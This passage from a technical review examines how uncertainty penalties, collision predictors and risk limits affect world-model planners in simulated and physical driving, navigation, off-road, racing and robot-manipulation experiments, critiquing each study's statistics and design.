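Liu and colleagues trained the system at one traffic density and tested it at half that density, about the same density and 1.5 times that density. It drove without a collision in 100%, 97.8% and 91.6% of tests, respectively. The rates for SafeDreamer, another planner with a world model and safety costs, were 91.2%, 85.0% and 78.5%.

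At the training density, success fell by 8.6 points to 89.2% when Liu and colleagues replaced the router with equal shares for all sources, and to 85.4% when they removed the rule-based driver. If the uncertainty signal helped, 8.6 points is an upper estimate of its contribution, because the router also responds to the traffic scene. Testing a router that received the scene but not the uncertainty would have isolated the signal's effect.

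The rule-based driver alone never crashed at any density, so the full system did worse on collisions than its own fallback. The full system may have driven faster or more smoothly, but the comparison includes no reward figure for the rule-based driver. The simulator also favored the rule-based driver, because the surrounding cars used the same two driver models with randomized settings. Real drivers would be harder for it to predict.

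### Training on hazards instead of avoiding the unknown

*Risk-Aware World Model Predictive Control for Generalizable End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents RaWMPC, a planner that takes nearly the opposite approach to an uncertainty penalty. The car performs dangerous actions in the simulator so that the model can learn where they lead.

During training, the planner generates 50 action sequences and ranks them by predicted cost. Sometimes it executes one of the lowest-cost sequences, and sometimes it deliberately executes one of the highest-cost sequences, such as one likely to cause a collision. The share of these hazardous choices rises to 30% by the end of training. The model learns from the simulator's record of what happened.

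When driving, RaWMPC compares ten candidate sequences by the cost

Σₖ ηₖ (−progressₖ + Σⱼ λⱼ Eₖⱼ),

where Eₖⱼ is the predicted probability of violation j at step k. The weights λⱼ are 10 for leaving the lane, 15 for ignoring a traffic sign and 30 for a collision. These weights apply to predicted danger, unlike the λ of an uncertainty penalty. The factor ηₖ gives less weight to distant steps because predictions there are less reliable, but it follows a fixed schedule and is the same in familiar and unfamiliar scenes.

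Sun and colleagues tested RaWMPC on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes with difficult interactions such as cut-ins and emergency braking. The system, which does not penalize model uncertainty, succeeded on 70.5% of the routes, slightly more than the 69.1% of the best earlier system in their comparison. Success fell to 61.7% when they removed the deliberately hazardous choices but kept the random and low-cost ones, and to 46.8% with only random choices.

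For a test under unfamiliar conditions, they trained several systems on sunny scenes alone or on sunny and rainy ones, then tested all of them in rain:

| System | Success after sunny and rainy training (%) | Success after sunny training only (%) | Relative loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAW (imitation) | 7.1 | 3.6 | 50 |
| WoTE (imitation) | 7.9 | 5.2 | 34 |
| SimLingo (imitation) | 13.7 | 9.0 | 34 |
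| RaWMPC | 15.0 | 10.8 | 28 |

RaWMPC had the highest success rate in both columns, and its rate fell by the smallest percentage. Its advantage in robustness is less clear on the benchmark's overall driving score, which fell 23% for RaWMPC and 22% for WoTE. All four systems also succeeded on at most 15% of the rainy drives, even after training in rain. It is unclear why these rates are so far below RaWMPC's 70.5% success rate on the full benchmark.

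A model trained on thousands of simulated crashes may predict with little uncertainty that a particular action causes a crash. The uncertainty penalty on that action will then be small, and only the task cost will discourage it.

RaWMPC's model failed to predict 16% of collisions with other vehicles. An uncertainty penalty could still help with any of these that an ensemble disagreed about.

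## A navigation test in which the penalty did not reduce collisions

An ensemble can only help reduce collisions if its networks tend to disagree where collisions happen. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) measured this in a simulated navigation task and found almost no relationship between disagreement and collisions. The robot collided in 26% of runs without an uncertainty penalty and in 34% with one. That increase could be chance, but the penalty clearly didn't help much. Nothing else led the planner to avoid obstacles, so the result is weaker evidence against the method than it first appears.

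### One planner, four risk terms

The robot has to reach a goal at least 4 m away in a 10-by-10-meter arena. Eight circular obstacles stand still, and four others move at up to 0.6 m/s and bounce off the walls. The robot detects them with a 32-beam lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances up to 5 m. A run ends when the robot hits an obstacle, reaches the goal or has taken 200 steps.

Wang trained the world models on 200 recorded runs, about 57,000 transitions. The planner uses MPC and compares 50 sampled action sequences, each ten steps long. The cost is

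C = d + 0.01 · Σₜ ‖aₜ‖² + λR,

where d is the predicted final distance to the goal, the middle term discourages large actions, and R is one of four risk terms:

- **Ensemble disagreement** is the average spread between three networks' predictions of the robot's state.
- **Minimum lidar distance** is the shortest distance to an obstacle anywhere along the plan, with the sign reversed so that close passes cost more.
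- **Time to collision** is the number of steps before an obstacle comes within 0.4 m, also with the sign reversed.
- **The collision predictor** is a small network that learned from about 50,000 state-action pairs whether a collision followed. The planner adds up its predicted probabilities along the plan.

The risk term varied across settings, while the planner and world model stayed the same. Each setting had 200 runs, with the same starting positions, goals and obstacle layouts. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

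| Penalty weight λ | Ensemble disagreement | Collision predictor | Time to collision | Minimum lidar distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 1 | 30 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 34 | 14 | 11 | 1 |

### Whether the increase is real

The rise from 26% to 34% is an increase from 52 collisions to 68. If the two sets of runs were independent, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 1 percentage point to an increase of 17. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that the penalty does not usefully reduce collisions, and weak evidence that it increases them.

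Since each setting used the same layouts, a paired test would be more sensitive. The appendix describes one but reports only a comparison of the disagreement penalty with the collision predictor at λ = 5 (p < 0.0001). This shows that the predictor works better than the penalty, but it doesn't show that the penalty is worse than using no penalty.

The result of the missing significance test depends on how many of the original 52 collisions the penalty prevented. A net increase of 16 collisions would be significant at the 5% level if the penalty prevented about 21 or fewer, but not if it prevented more.

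The 26% baseline collision rate at λ = 0 is also puzzling, because it matches none of the results from a separate comparison without any risk term. In that comparison, the four types of world model collided in 12%, 14%, 18% and 38% of runs, with the three-network ensemble at 38%. If the penalty test used that ensemble, its collision rate at λ = 0 should have been close to 38%, and 34% would then be a slight improvement.

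For each type of world model, the collision rates in four batches of 50 runs lie within 4 percentage points of each other, although chance alone would typically spread them over 10 points or more. Reusing the same layouts in every batch could explain the narrow spread, but then the 200 runs would provide less independent evidence than 200 runs on different layouts would. This is a single-author workshop paper, and nobody appears to have published a replication.

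### Dangerous but predictable

According to Wang, the penalty did not reduce collisions because the model can be certain where collisions are likely, as at the busy junction described earlier, and uncertain where there is nothing to hit, as in the empty car park.

Suppose the robot can cross open floor that appears in few recordings, or take a narrow corridor that appears in many. An obstacle is coming through the corridor, and the corridor plan would pass within 0.2 m of it. These numbers are invented:

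| Plan | Distance left to goal (m) | Disagreement | Closest obstacle (m) | Cost at λ = 0 | Cost at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Corridor | 3.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

Without the penalty, the robot crosses the open floor. At λ = 5 it takes the corridor, because the networks' predictions are similar there. If the recordings had covered the open floor and not the corridor, the same penalty would have kept the robot out of danger.

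To measure how often uncertainty and danger coincide, Wang compared ensemble disagreement with closeness to the nearest obstacle in about 50,000 states the robot visited. The correlation was 0.108, so closeness accounts for only about 1% of the variation in disagreement. The correlation was 0.04 in open areas, 0.21 near static obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones.

Wang attributes the penalty's failure to the negative correlation of −0.06, but that is close to zero, and the overall correlation is slightly positive. Disagreement was also higher in a randomly chosen collision state than in a randomly chosen safe one about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Disagreement therefore carried almost no information about collisions, which is more consistent with a penalty that had no effect than with one that steered the robot into obstacles.

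The correlation also misses the differences in disagreement between actions, which the penalty acts on, because Wang averaged the disagreement over 20 actions for each state. The disagreement is itself a noisy estimate because it comes from three networks. For a single predicted quantity, the spread of three values is typically off by about half.

A more basic problem is that three of the four types of world model, as the appendix describes them, receive no obstacle positions. They predict the robot's next state from its current state and action alone, and the obstacles are in new places in every run. Disagreement would then be the same whether an obstacle was 10 cm or 3 m ahead, so the design would produce a correlation near zero.

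The result may not apply to world models that predict traffic or camera images. In *Deep Active Inference with Diffusion Policy and Multiple Timescale World Model* (2025), a real robot navigated using a world model that predicted what its camera would see. Most of its failures coincided with prediction errors near close-up or similar-looking objects, so prediction was hard in some of the places where the robot was likely to hit something.

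Wang limits the claim to partly observed settings with sharp boundaries between safety and failure, and expects uncertainty penalties to work better in smooth, fully observed tasks. The claim could still apply to driving, which is partly observed and has equally sharp boundaries.

### The alternatives also use the world model

Wang presents the other three risk terms as feedback from the world rather than from the model, and writes that none of them requires the model to predict where the robot will be. According to the appendix, however, the planner calculates lidar distances from each *predicted* robot position and applies the collision predictor to predicted states. If the world model misjudges how sharply the robot can turn, a plan that would hit an obstacle may appear to miss it.

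The two lidar-based terms don't rely on the model to predict obstacles, though. The planner assumes that obstacles stay where they are currently observed, and updates their positions when it replans. Like Sobal and colleagues' planner with separate models, this one can't make an obstacle disappear from its predictions by choosing strange actions.

Minimum lidar distance predictably worked best, because the simulator counts a collision when the robot comes within 5 cm of an obstacle. At λ = 5, an extra meter of clearance counts as much as five meters of progress, so the robot might achieve its 1% collision rate partly by waiting in the largest gap until time runs out. Wang doesn't report how often the robot reached its goal in this comparison.

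The collision predictor is a more general alternative to the uncertainty penalty, because it could also learn to predict failures that distance doesn't capture, such as spilling a drink. On held-out data, it scored a collision state higher than a safe one 97% of the time. This result is hard to explain if its only inputs are the robot's state and action, as stated. Without lidar readings, the network couldn't locate randomly placed obstacles, so the description is probably incomplete.

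A predictor of this kind also needs examples of failure. These are easy to generate in a simulator, but the Interstate 80 recordings contained no collisions among the test cars. The predictor can also be wrong in unfamiliar situations without any sign of error. *Socially Aware Robot Crowd Navigation via Online Uncertainty-Driven Risk Adaptation* (2025) addresses this by training an ensemble to predict risk directly, so that disagreement among its members reflects uncertainty about risk. Researchers have also tried this idea on physical vehicles.

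### The case for keeping the penalty

Defenders can reply that the penalty is meant to prevent model exploitation, not to detect obstacles, so it should follow the model's errors, as MOPO's theorem assumes. *Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (2020) sets the same requirement for an uncertainty score. Wang recommends rejecting any risk signal whose correlation with real failures is below 0.3, but that check would also reject a penalty that prevented exploitation perfectly.

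The task cost is supposed to make the planner avoid obstacles, but at λ = 0 this planner's cost has no obstacle term. MPUR's policies, by contrast, had a proximity cost both with and without the uncertainty penalty. In the corridor example, subtracting the distance to the closest obstacle from the penalized costs gives 3.0 for the open floor and 3.8 for the corridor, so the robot takes the open floor again.

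The planner also probably did not exploit the world model's errors much, so the penalty had little to prevent. Choosing among 50 sampled plans is a weak search compared with the gradient-based training that ruined the unpenalized highway policies. When Wang increased the training data for one world model from 25 runs to 400, its prediction error fell by 70%, but the average reward only rose from −2.27 to −2.13. If the planner had been exploiting the model's errors, the reward should have risen more.

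A fairer test would add the uncertainty penalty to a cost that already covers collisions. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, came close to this with a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling it. A safety filter overrode the arm's policy when it predicted a failure, when the world model was too uncertain, or in either case. Each version had 1,000 starting positions:

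| Filter | Failed (%) | Unfinished (%) | Succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 1 | 58 |
| Learned failure classifier | 30 | 1 | 68 |
| Uncertainty limit | 28 | 1 | 71 |
| Both | 20 | 8 | 72 |

Adding the uncertainty limit to the classifier reduced failures by a third, although most of the avoided failures became unfinished attempts rather than successes. The version that used only the uncertainty limit was trained on successful attempts alone, so its world model differed too. The filter imposes a hard limit, which is closer to MOReL than to a weighted penalty.

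Seo and colleagues also illustrate why a failure classifier is not enough on its own. They trained a world model on data from a simulated car that never entered a forbidden region. When the model had to predict what would happen if the car drove into that region, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A classifier that uses only the predicted state will rate that plan as safe.

The reply still depends on whether disagreement tracks model error, and recent evidence on that is mixed. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested a published ensemble on data from a four-legged robot. Disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, but it was far too small. Only 4.6% of errors were within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a calibrated model. A larger λ can compensate for a constant underestimate, but here the gap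 grew as the model predicted further ahead.

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found that disagreement can fail even to rank predictions by their error. In a simulated running task, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the error when the robot acted much as it had in training, but 0.03 when it acted randomly. The penalty would need to work for unusual actions because a planner's search includes many of them.

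More data may not fix the errors that all the networks share. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a model too simple for its task can still mislead a planner after training has removed the model's epistemic uncertainty.

### When uncertainty does predict failure

Other driving studies have found a strong connection between uncertainty and real failures. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) trained steering networks on sunny laps in a simulator. They then examined 265 failures in which a car left the track, either in unfamiliar weather and darkness or because they had deliberately given the car a faulty network.

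Disagreement among five networks gave a warning one second before all of these failures and three seconds before an average of 84% of them. Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) had reported preliminary signs of rising uncertainty up to five seconds before a crash in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*.

Some of this success may come from recognizing bad weather. Grewal and colleagues say they counted false alarms on ordinary sunny laps, so an alarm that went off whenever it snowed would also have scored well. The faulty networks are a harder test because they drove in sunshine, and the ensemble still caught 81% of those failures three seconds ahead. These networks predict steering angles and aren't world models, but the result suggests that uncertainty is a useful warning when unfamiliarity causes the failure. It may be less useful in Wang's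 arena, where the robot could hit an ordinary obstacle.

The choice of estimator also matters. In *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty was constantly high, and dropout was better than the ensemble at helping a robot choose safe actions around people.

Dropout has also failed to detect dangerous changes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018) describes a robot that learned to avoid cooperative robots, which moved out of its way. When it then met uncooperative ones, its uncertainty did not rise significantly. The paper suggests that dropout may have been overconfident, or that the uncooperative robots may not have looked new, since cooperative ones also move in straight lines when far away.

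## Tests on physical vehicles

Researchers have also added uncertainty penalties and limits to the planners of real vehicles, with modest but mostly positive results. A small car that accounted for uncertainty had 13% fewer high-speed crashes while it learned to drive. A legged robot needed fewer human interventions when it avoided unfamiliar ground, and remote-controlled race cars drove better and more safely. These vehicles are all far smaller than a passenger car, and where the papers state a speed, it is close to walking pace.

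### Slowing down when a crash is hard to rule out

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) trained a drone and a one-tenth-scale car to avoid obstacles using only a camera. Henaff and colleagues cite the drone controller as a related method. The car's network predicts the probability of a collision in the next two seconds from the current image and a planned sequence of actions. It is narrower than a world model because it doesn't predict the next state, but its uncertainty is about collisions, whereas Wang's planner penalized uncertainty about the robot's own movement.

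The planner minimizes

C = C_task + P̃ · λ_coll · v²,

where C_task measures how far the vehicle is from its target speed, v is its speed and λ_coll sets the importance of collisions. P̃ is a deliberately pessimistic collision probability:

P̃ = L(m + λ_std · s), with L(y) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ).

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the networks' raw scores, and λ_std is the penalty weight. The car chooses an action as follows:

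1. The camera supplies a gray image of 32 by 18 pixels.
2. The planner considers 49 fixed candidates, each a curve driven at constant speed.
3. An ensemble of five networks, with dropout left on, scores each candidate.
4. The planner calculates m, s, P̃ and the total cost for each one.
5. The car executes the first half-second of the cheapest candidate, then repeats the process.

The planner adds the uncertainty before applying L because L flattens near 0 and 1. If the raw scores average −8, they can differ by several points and still all become probabilities near zero, which would hide the disagreement.

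The following numbers are invented. The car has a target speed of 1.2 m/s and can drive at that speed or at 0.4 m/s. The average raw score is −3 everywhere, so without the uncertainty term the predicted collision probability is always about 5%. The weight λ_coll is 5, and the task cost is the difference between the car's speed and the target speed.

| Situation | P̃ | Cost at 1.2 m/s | Cost at 0.4 m/s | Choice |
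|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty term | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.84 | Fast |
| Familiar place (s = 0.5, λ_std = 1) | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.86 | Fast |
| Unfamiliar place (s = 2, λ_std = 1) | 0.27 | 1.94 | 1.02 | Slow |

Because the uncertainty is multiplied by the squared speed, the penalty is close to zero when the car is barely moving. The car can therefore enter an unfamiliar place slowly, while the plain penalty C + λU would discourage it from entering at all.

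The car learned from its own crashes over ten rounds of driving and retraining. Each round apparently had 20 drives of up to five seconds, five from each of four starting positions, which fits the paper's figure of about 15 minutes of driving per experiment. Kahn and colleagues ran two experiments with the uncertainty term (λ_std = 1) and two without it (λ_std = 0). With the term, the car had 13% fewer crashes at speeds above 0.6 m/s. Both versions reached similar speeds and ended up avoiding collisions in almost 70% of drives.

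With so few experiments, a 13% reduction is weak evidence that the uncertainty term helps. If the car had 100 fast crashes in 400 drives without the term and 87 in 400 with it, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 30% of the time, even if all the drives were independent.

The effect was larger on the drone, which had to fly around one obstacle at a target speed of 1.6 m/s. Each experiment started with six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes, and continued with five rounds of learning. Kahn and colleagues ran five experiments with λ_std at 2 and five with it at 0. They report substantially fewer collisions with the uncertainty term, especially at higher speeds, although they show the counts only in a graph. With the term, the drone also took longer to approach its target speed, and its final task performance was worse.

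Some of the reduction in collisions could therefore come from flying more slowly. Kahn and colleagues tested this explanation in simulation by replacing the uncertainty estimate with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made the drone worse at its task without making it safer. A constant of 100 made it much safer but much worse at its task. The uncertainty estimate gave a better tradeoff between safety and performance, so it must have carried some information about where to be careful. They didn't report this comparison for the real drone, whose estimate came from five networks instead of the 50 used in simulation.

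The definition of a collision also casts doubt on the results. To protect the drone, a pilot took over whenever a crash looked imminent, and each takeover counted as a collision. If the pilots knew which version was flying, their expectations could have affected the count.

These experiments also differ from the highway tests of MPUR in that they count crashes during learning, when a cautious vehicle can collect data from gentle collisions and become more confident. A vehicle trained entirely on recordings can't collect such data. Kahn and colleagues warn that too much pessimism could leave a robot "perpetually scared", while too much optimism could cause a catastrophic crash.

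### A soft cost and a hard limit

In *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2023) use the same world model first to seek uncertainty and then to avoid it. The model's five networks predict the car's forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turning. During exploration, the planner subtracts a measure of the networks' disagreement from the cost it minimizes, so it favors maneuvers that the networks can't yet predict, such as drifting around a corner.

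Exploration worked best when the planner sought only epistemic uncertainty. When Kim and colleagues used a measure that also included aleatoric uncertainty, the resulting models' driving improved at first but got worse after 100 of the 300 rounds. They suggest that the car kept collecting similar data from ordinary driving, where noise alone made the predictions uncertain.

Once the car is deployed, the sign changes and the planner avoids both kinds of uncertainty. Its cost becomes

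C = C_task + w₁U + w₂ · [1 if U > ξ, otherwise 0],

where w₁ is 1,000, w₂ is 10,000 and the threshold ξ is 0.15. (A small cost for the control inputs is left out here.) The second term is the soft cost, and the third is the hard limit. A step with an uncertainty of 0.14 adds 140 to the cost, while one with an uncertainty of 0.16 adds 10,160. The limit is still a finite number, about the same as the penalty for leaving the track, so the planner can exceed it if every alternative is worse.

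Kim and colleagues compared four planners on a simulated Land Rover, which drove over rough ground with large bumps at a target speed of 30 km/h:

| Planner | Peak vertical acceleration (m/s²) | Peak roll rate (rad/s) | Peak pitch rate (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty cost | 28.2 | 2.46 | 1.10 |
| Soft cost | 23.3 | 2.06 | 2.22 |
| Soft cost and hard limit | 9.4 | 1.56 | 1.15 |
| Stricter hard limit only (ξ = 0.02) | 10.6 | 1.60 | 1.11 |

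(The paper labels the first column as vertical velocity. A car moving vertically at 28 m/s would be falling at about 100 km/h, so the velocity and acceleration labels are probably swapped.)

Without an uncertainty cost, the car drove over the bumps and eventually overturned. With the soft cost, it avoided some of them but not the largest. With the hard limit added, it slowed before that bump and took a detour. Uncertainty was a good guide here because the large bumps were both dangerous and hard to predict, unlike the obstacles in Wang's arena.

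Kim and colleagues tested only one weight for the soft cost, so the comparison doesn't show that a hard limit is necessary. A weight of 10,000 might also have kept the car off the largest bump, though it would have made the car avoid mildly uncertain ground more often.

All of these measurements come from simulation. The paper also describes tests with a one-fifth-scale wheeled robot, but those took place in two other simulators and covered exploration and ordinary driving without an uncertainty penalty. Kim and colleagues report in an appendix that they successfully transferred the method to real off-road vehicles, using a lidar sensor to map the terrain. The appendix refers readers to the project page for the results and gives no speeds, number of runs or comparison without the penalty. The physical trials therefore show that the controller can run on a real vehicle, but they don't measure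 how much the penalty helps.

### Unfamiliar ground

Off-road robots also encounter ground that looks solid but gives way under their wheels. In *EVORA*, Cai, Ancha and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict *traction*, the ratio of a robot's actual speed to its commanded speed. Their planner treats the two kinds of uncertainty differently.

For aleatoric uncertainty, the planner uses the average of the worst outcomes. Suppose a patch of bushes gives a traction of 0.9 with probability 0.7 and 0.1 with probability 0.3. The average is 0.66, so a robot commanded to drive at 1.5 m/s should average about 1 m/s. The average over the worst 60% of outcomes is 0.5, which gives 0.75 m/s. The robot will still cross the bushes if the shortcut saves enough time at that speed.

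For epistemic uncertainty, a second network estimates how common each patch's features were in the training data. The planner avoids any patch that scores below a threshold, whatever traction the first network predicts. This requires no ensemble, so the computation is light enough for a small robot.

Cai and colleagues first tested this second part in simulation, using recordings from two forests. They trained on one forest and tested in a model of the other. Avoiding unfamiliar terrain improved the success rate by up to 30%, and at a strict threshold the robot reached its goal almost every time. Stricter thresholds also made trips longer.

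Cai and colleagues compared two ways of keeping the robot away from such terrain. One assigned it zero traction, so that any imagined robot entering it would get stuck. The other added a large penalty to the cost. Success rates were similar, but the robot reached its goal faster with the penalty. They explain that the penalty made it easier for the planner to find a way around.

Cai and colleagues' result seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, who found a soft cost too weak on its own, because the two papers use "soft" for different things. The penalty that worked for Cai and colleagues is large and applies only to terrain beyond a threshold, so it closely resembles what Kim and colleagues call a hard limit. Both results favor a large but finite cost that starts at a threshold. A small cost that grows in proportion to uncertainty may be too weak to prevent a dangerous plan, and an absolute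 barrier can make it difficult to find any plan.

Cai and colleagues then tested a physical car, 33 cm long, in an indoor arena of 9.6 by 8 meters with artificial turf and fallen fake trees. The car drove at up to 1.5 m/s and could take a shortcut through the vegetation or a longer, clear route. For each setting, it attempted five runs of two laps.

When the planner used the average over the worst 80% of outcomes, the car completed all five runs and had the best times. When it used the average over all outcomes, the car turned too late to take the shortcut. That planner and one that assumed no slipping were both slower and more likely to collide. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 48%. The car had trained in similar vegetation, so this experiment tests caution about aleatoric uncertainty but not a penalty on epistemic uncertainty.

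In outdoor trials, Cai and colleagues trained a traction model on five minutes of walking data from Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, and sent the robot through grass and dense bushes. They report that avoiding unfamiliar terrain reduced human interventions on a route chosen to test this behavior. These trials came closer than the indoor races to the situation the penalty is meant for, since the robot had little training data and had to build its map while walking. However, interventions are an indirect measure of safety, because a cautious operator may stop a robot that would have managed on its own.

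### Wider margins on a race track

A race car's controller can keep the car farther from the edge of the track wherever its predictions are less certain. Several such controllers use a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives each prediction a standard deviation σ, which is small near recorded data and grows with distance from it. The Gaussian process typically learns only the difference between a simple physics model's predictions and the car's actual motion.

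*Cautious Model Predictive Control Using Gaussian Process Regression* uses this uncertainty in a *chance constraint*, a requirement that the car stay within its limits with at least a given probability. If the errors follow a bell curve, the constraint on the car's position becomes

|predicted distance from the center line| ≤ w − kσ,

where w is half the usable width of the track and k depends on the chosen probability. With k at 2, the chance of crossing a given edge is at most about 2.3% at each predicted moment.

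For example, suppose w is 20 cm. In a corner the car has driven many times, σ might be 1 cm, and the car can use 18 cm on each side of the center line. At speeds higher than any in the data, σ might be 5 cm, which leaves only 10 cm. The controller must then take a tighter line, and it will usually have to slow down. As the car collects data, σ shrinks and the car can use more of the track.

An engineer can choose an acceptable probability more easily than a penalty weight λ, which has no natural units. But the probability is accurate only if σ is. If σ is five times too small, a nominal 2.3% chance of crossing the edge is actually about 34%. Singh found an underestimate at least that large in a neural ensemble, though a Gaussian process may be better calibrated.

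The paper reports that, in tests on remote-controlled race cars with a new decision every 20 milliseconds, the method performed better and more safely than a nominal controller, which lacks the learned correction. The Gaussian process both improves the predictions and supplies σ, so this comparison measures the two effects together. Testing the corrected model with σ set to zero would isolate the benefit of caution.

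*L4acados* (2024), a software package for using learned models in MPC, includes a similar test on a 1:24-scale car. With real driving data, the uncertainty-aware controller became less conservative and drove better while staying within the track limits. In simulation, even a controller that knew the car's exact equations sometimes broke its softer safety limits. The paper attributes this to communication delays in the simulator and the short time available to optimize each plan. A margin based only on the model's uncertainty wouldn't cover either problem, so a real car needs extra margin.

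Newer work on racing is not always tested on hardware. *Learning-based model predictive control with moving horizon state estimation for autonomous racing* (2025) adds a Gaussian process to a controller for both steering and speed. It reports strong results on two race tracks but leaves experimental validation to future work.

### From small robots to traffic

Physical trials can change which planner looks best. In Cai and colleagues' simulations, the planner with the highest success rate assumed no slipping and penalized vegetation heavily. On the real car, that planner understeered. Another planner estimated the worst outcomes by sampling possible traction maps. It sampled 1,024 maps in simulation, but the car's onboard computer could handle only 400. On the car, this planner sometimes stopped near obstacles.

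The trials also show that a vehicle can compute uncertainty while driving if the model is small. Kahn and colleagues kept the computation fast enough by using networks with two layers of 40 units and a short list of fixed plans. Sobal and colleagues' highway planner, by contrast, took more than a second for each action with the coupled model, even without the penalty. A city car would need a much larger model than Kahn's to represent other drivers, so these results don't show that it could compute the same penalty in time.

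Slow robots also have an easy fallback, which is to stop. At a braking rate of 6 m/s², a car moving at 1.2 m/s stops in 12 cm, while a two-second plan covers 2.4 m. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the car needs 75 m to stop, but a two-second plan covers only 60 m. A controller with that planning horizon would detect an unfamiliar hazard too late to stop before reaching it.

None of the measured trials included traffic. Kahn and colleagues' car faced a static obstacle and the walls around it, and Cai and colleagues' robots moved around vegetation. Hesitation caused by an uncertainty penalty is fairly harmless there, but at a busy junction it could confuse a driver who expects the vehicle to go.

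These tests involve very little driving by road-safety standards. Kahn and colleagues ran two car experiments at each setting that lasted about 30 minutes in total, enough for at most 2.2 km at the target speed. Cai and colleagues ran ten indoor laps at each setting, totaling less than 300 m. Even if a vehicle drove 2.2 km without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as one every 700 m or so. Small trials can detect a large improvement in a robot that crashes often, but measuring the rate of rare crashes takes mileage that only commercial fleets accumulate.

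## Simulated robot manipulation

Simulated robot arms can repeat a task thousands of times, so researchers can detect small effects that a few laps with a physical car would miss. In the largest test of this kind, the best penalty weights raised success rates on two manipulation tasks by less than two percentage points. Averaging the predictions of several models has sometimes helped much more. Penalizing unfamiliar states also produced larger gains with rope and cloth, but the researchers tested only five scenes per task.

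### Contact and dropped objects

Manipulation requires contact, which makes the dynamics change abruptly. Moving a finger toward a cup has no effect on the cup until they touch, and then the same movement pushes it. Nagabandi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Deep Dynamics Models for Learning Dexterous Manipulation* that when a hand holds a loose object, most movements would drop it. A small error in the model can therefore turn a predicted success into a failure.

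In other ways, manipulation is easier to study than driving. An arm usually works alone, so there is little aleatoric uncertainty about what other agents will do, and experimenters don't have to choose between replayed and reactive traffic. Failure usually means a dropped or missed object, so a robot can practice and learn from its failures.

Contact can also make an uncertainty penalty counterproductive. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, the ensemble's uncertainty rose when a simulated finger touched the spinner it was supposed to turn, so a penalty would discourage the finger from touching it. But the planner was especially prone to exploiting the model's errors in tasks where two moving bodies touch, so ignoring uncertainty there would be risky too.

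The same paper found that a planner can exploit a model even when the model predicts contact well. In a ball-in-cup task, the model predicted collisions correctly for ordinary movements, and it predicted the ball passing through the cup only in plans that the planner's search had found. Checking a model against recorded movements can miss this kind of error.

### Averaging and penalizing

Planners can use an ensemble in two ways. They can average the reward that its members predict, as Chua and colleagues did, or they can also subtract a penalty for disagreement. Suppose three networks predict the reward for two ways of rotating a pair of balls in a robot's palm. The numbers are invented:

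| Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean − 0.5 × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick flip | 12 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| Slow roll | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Network 1 alone scores the flip 5 points above the roll. Averaging across the networks reduces the flip's lead to 1 point, so the planner still chooses the flip. The planner switches to the roll at a penalty weight of about 0.27, so it chooses the roll at a weight of 0.5.

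A penalty can also make the planner reject a plan that no network rates below the alternative, a mistake that averaging can't cause. If the networks predicted 7, 10 and 13 for the flip, none would rate it below the roll. But at a penalty weight of 2, the flip would score only 5.1, and the planner would choose the roll.

Averaging predicted rewards across networks can make a planner very cautious if the reward function penalizes failure heavily. In Nagabandi and colleagues' ball-rotating task, dropping a ball subtracts 500 points. If one of three networks predicts a drop, the plan's average reward falls by about 167 points, even without a penalty for disagreement between the networks.

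### What ensembles contribute without a penalty

Nagabandi and colleagues call their method PDDM, for online planning with deep dynamics models. For the ball task, it controls a simulated hand with 24 joints as follows:

1. The planner samples 700 smooth action sequences, each covering the next 0.7 seconds.
2. Three networks predict the result of each sequence, and the planner averages their predicted rewards.
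3. The planner combines the sequences into a single plan, giving each one a weight of e^(γR), where R is its average reward. A larger γ gives more influence to the best sequences.
4. The hand executes the first action, and the planner replans.

The networks retrain on new data between rounds of practice. The simulated hand learned to rotate the balls using 100,000 time steps, or about 2.7 hours, of experience. The researchers later repeated the task with a physical hand.

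In simulated tests that varied the number of networks, an ensemble helped, especially early in training, when a single network could overfit badly and lead to overconfident, harmful behavior. This fits the idea that practice gradually corrects the planner's exploitation of model errors. The paper shows the effect only as curves and doesn't test a penalty for disagreement among the networks.

An ensemble was not enough to solve the task, since the planner of Chua and colleagues also averages over one and Nagabandi and colleagues couldn't get it to succeed with the balls. PDDM's smoother action sequences and softer way of combining them made a large difference. The hand reached new states as it practiced, but nobody created unfamiliar conditions on purpose in these tests.

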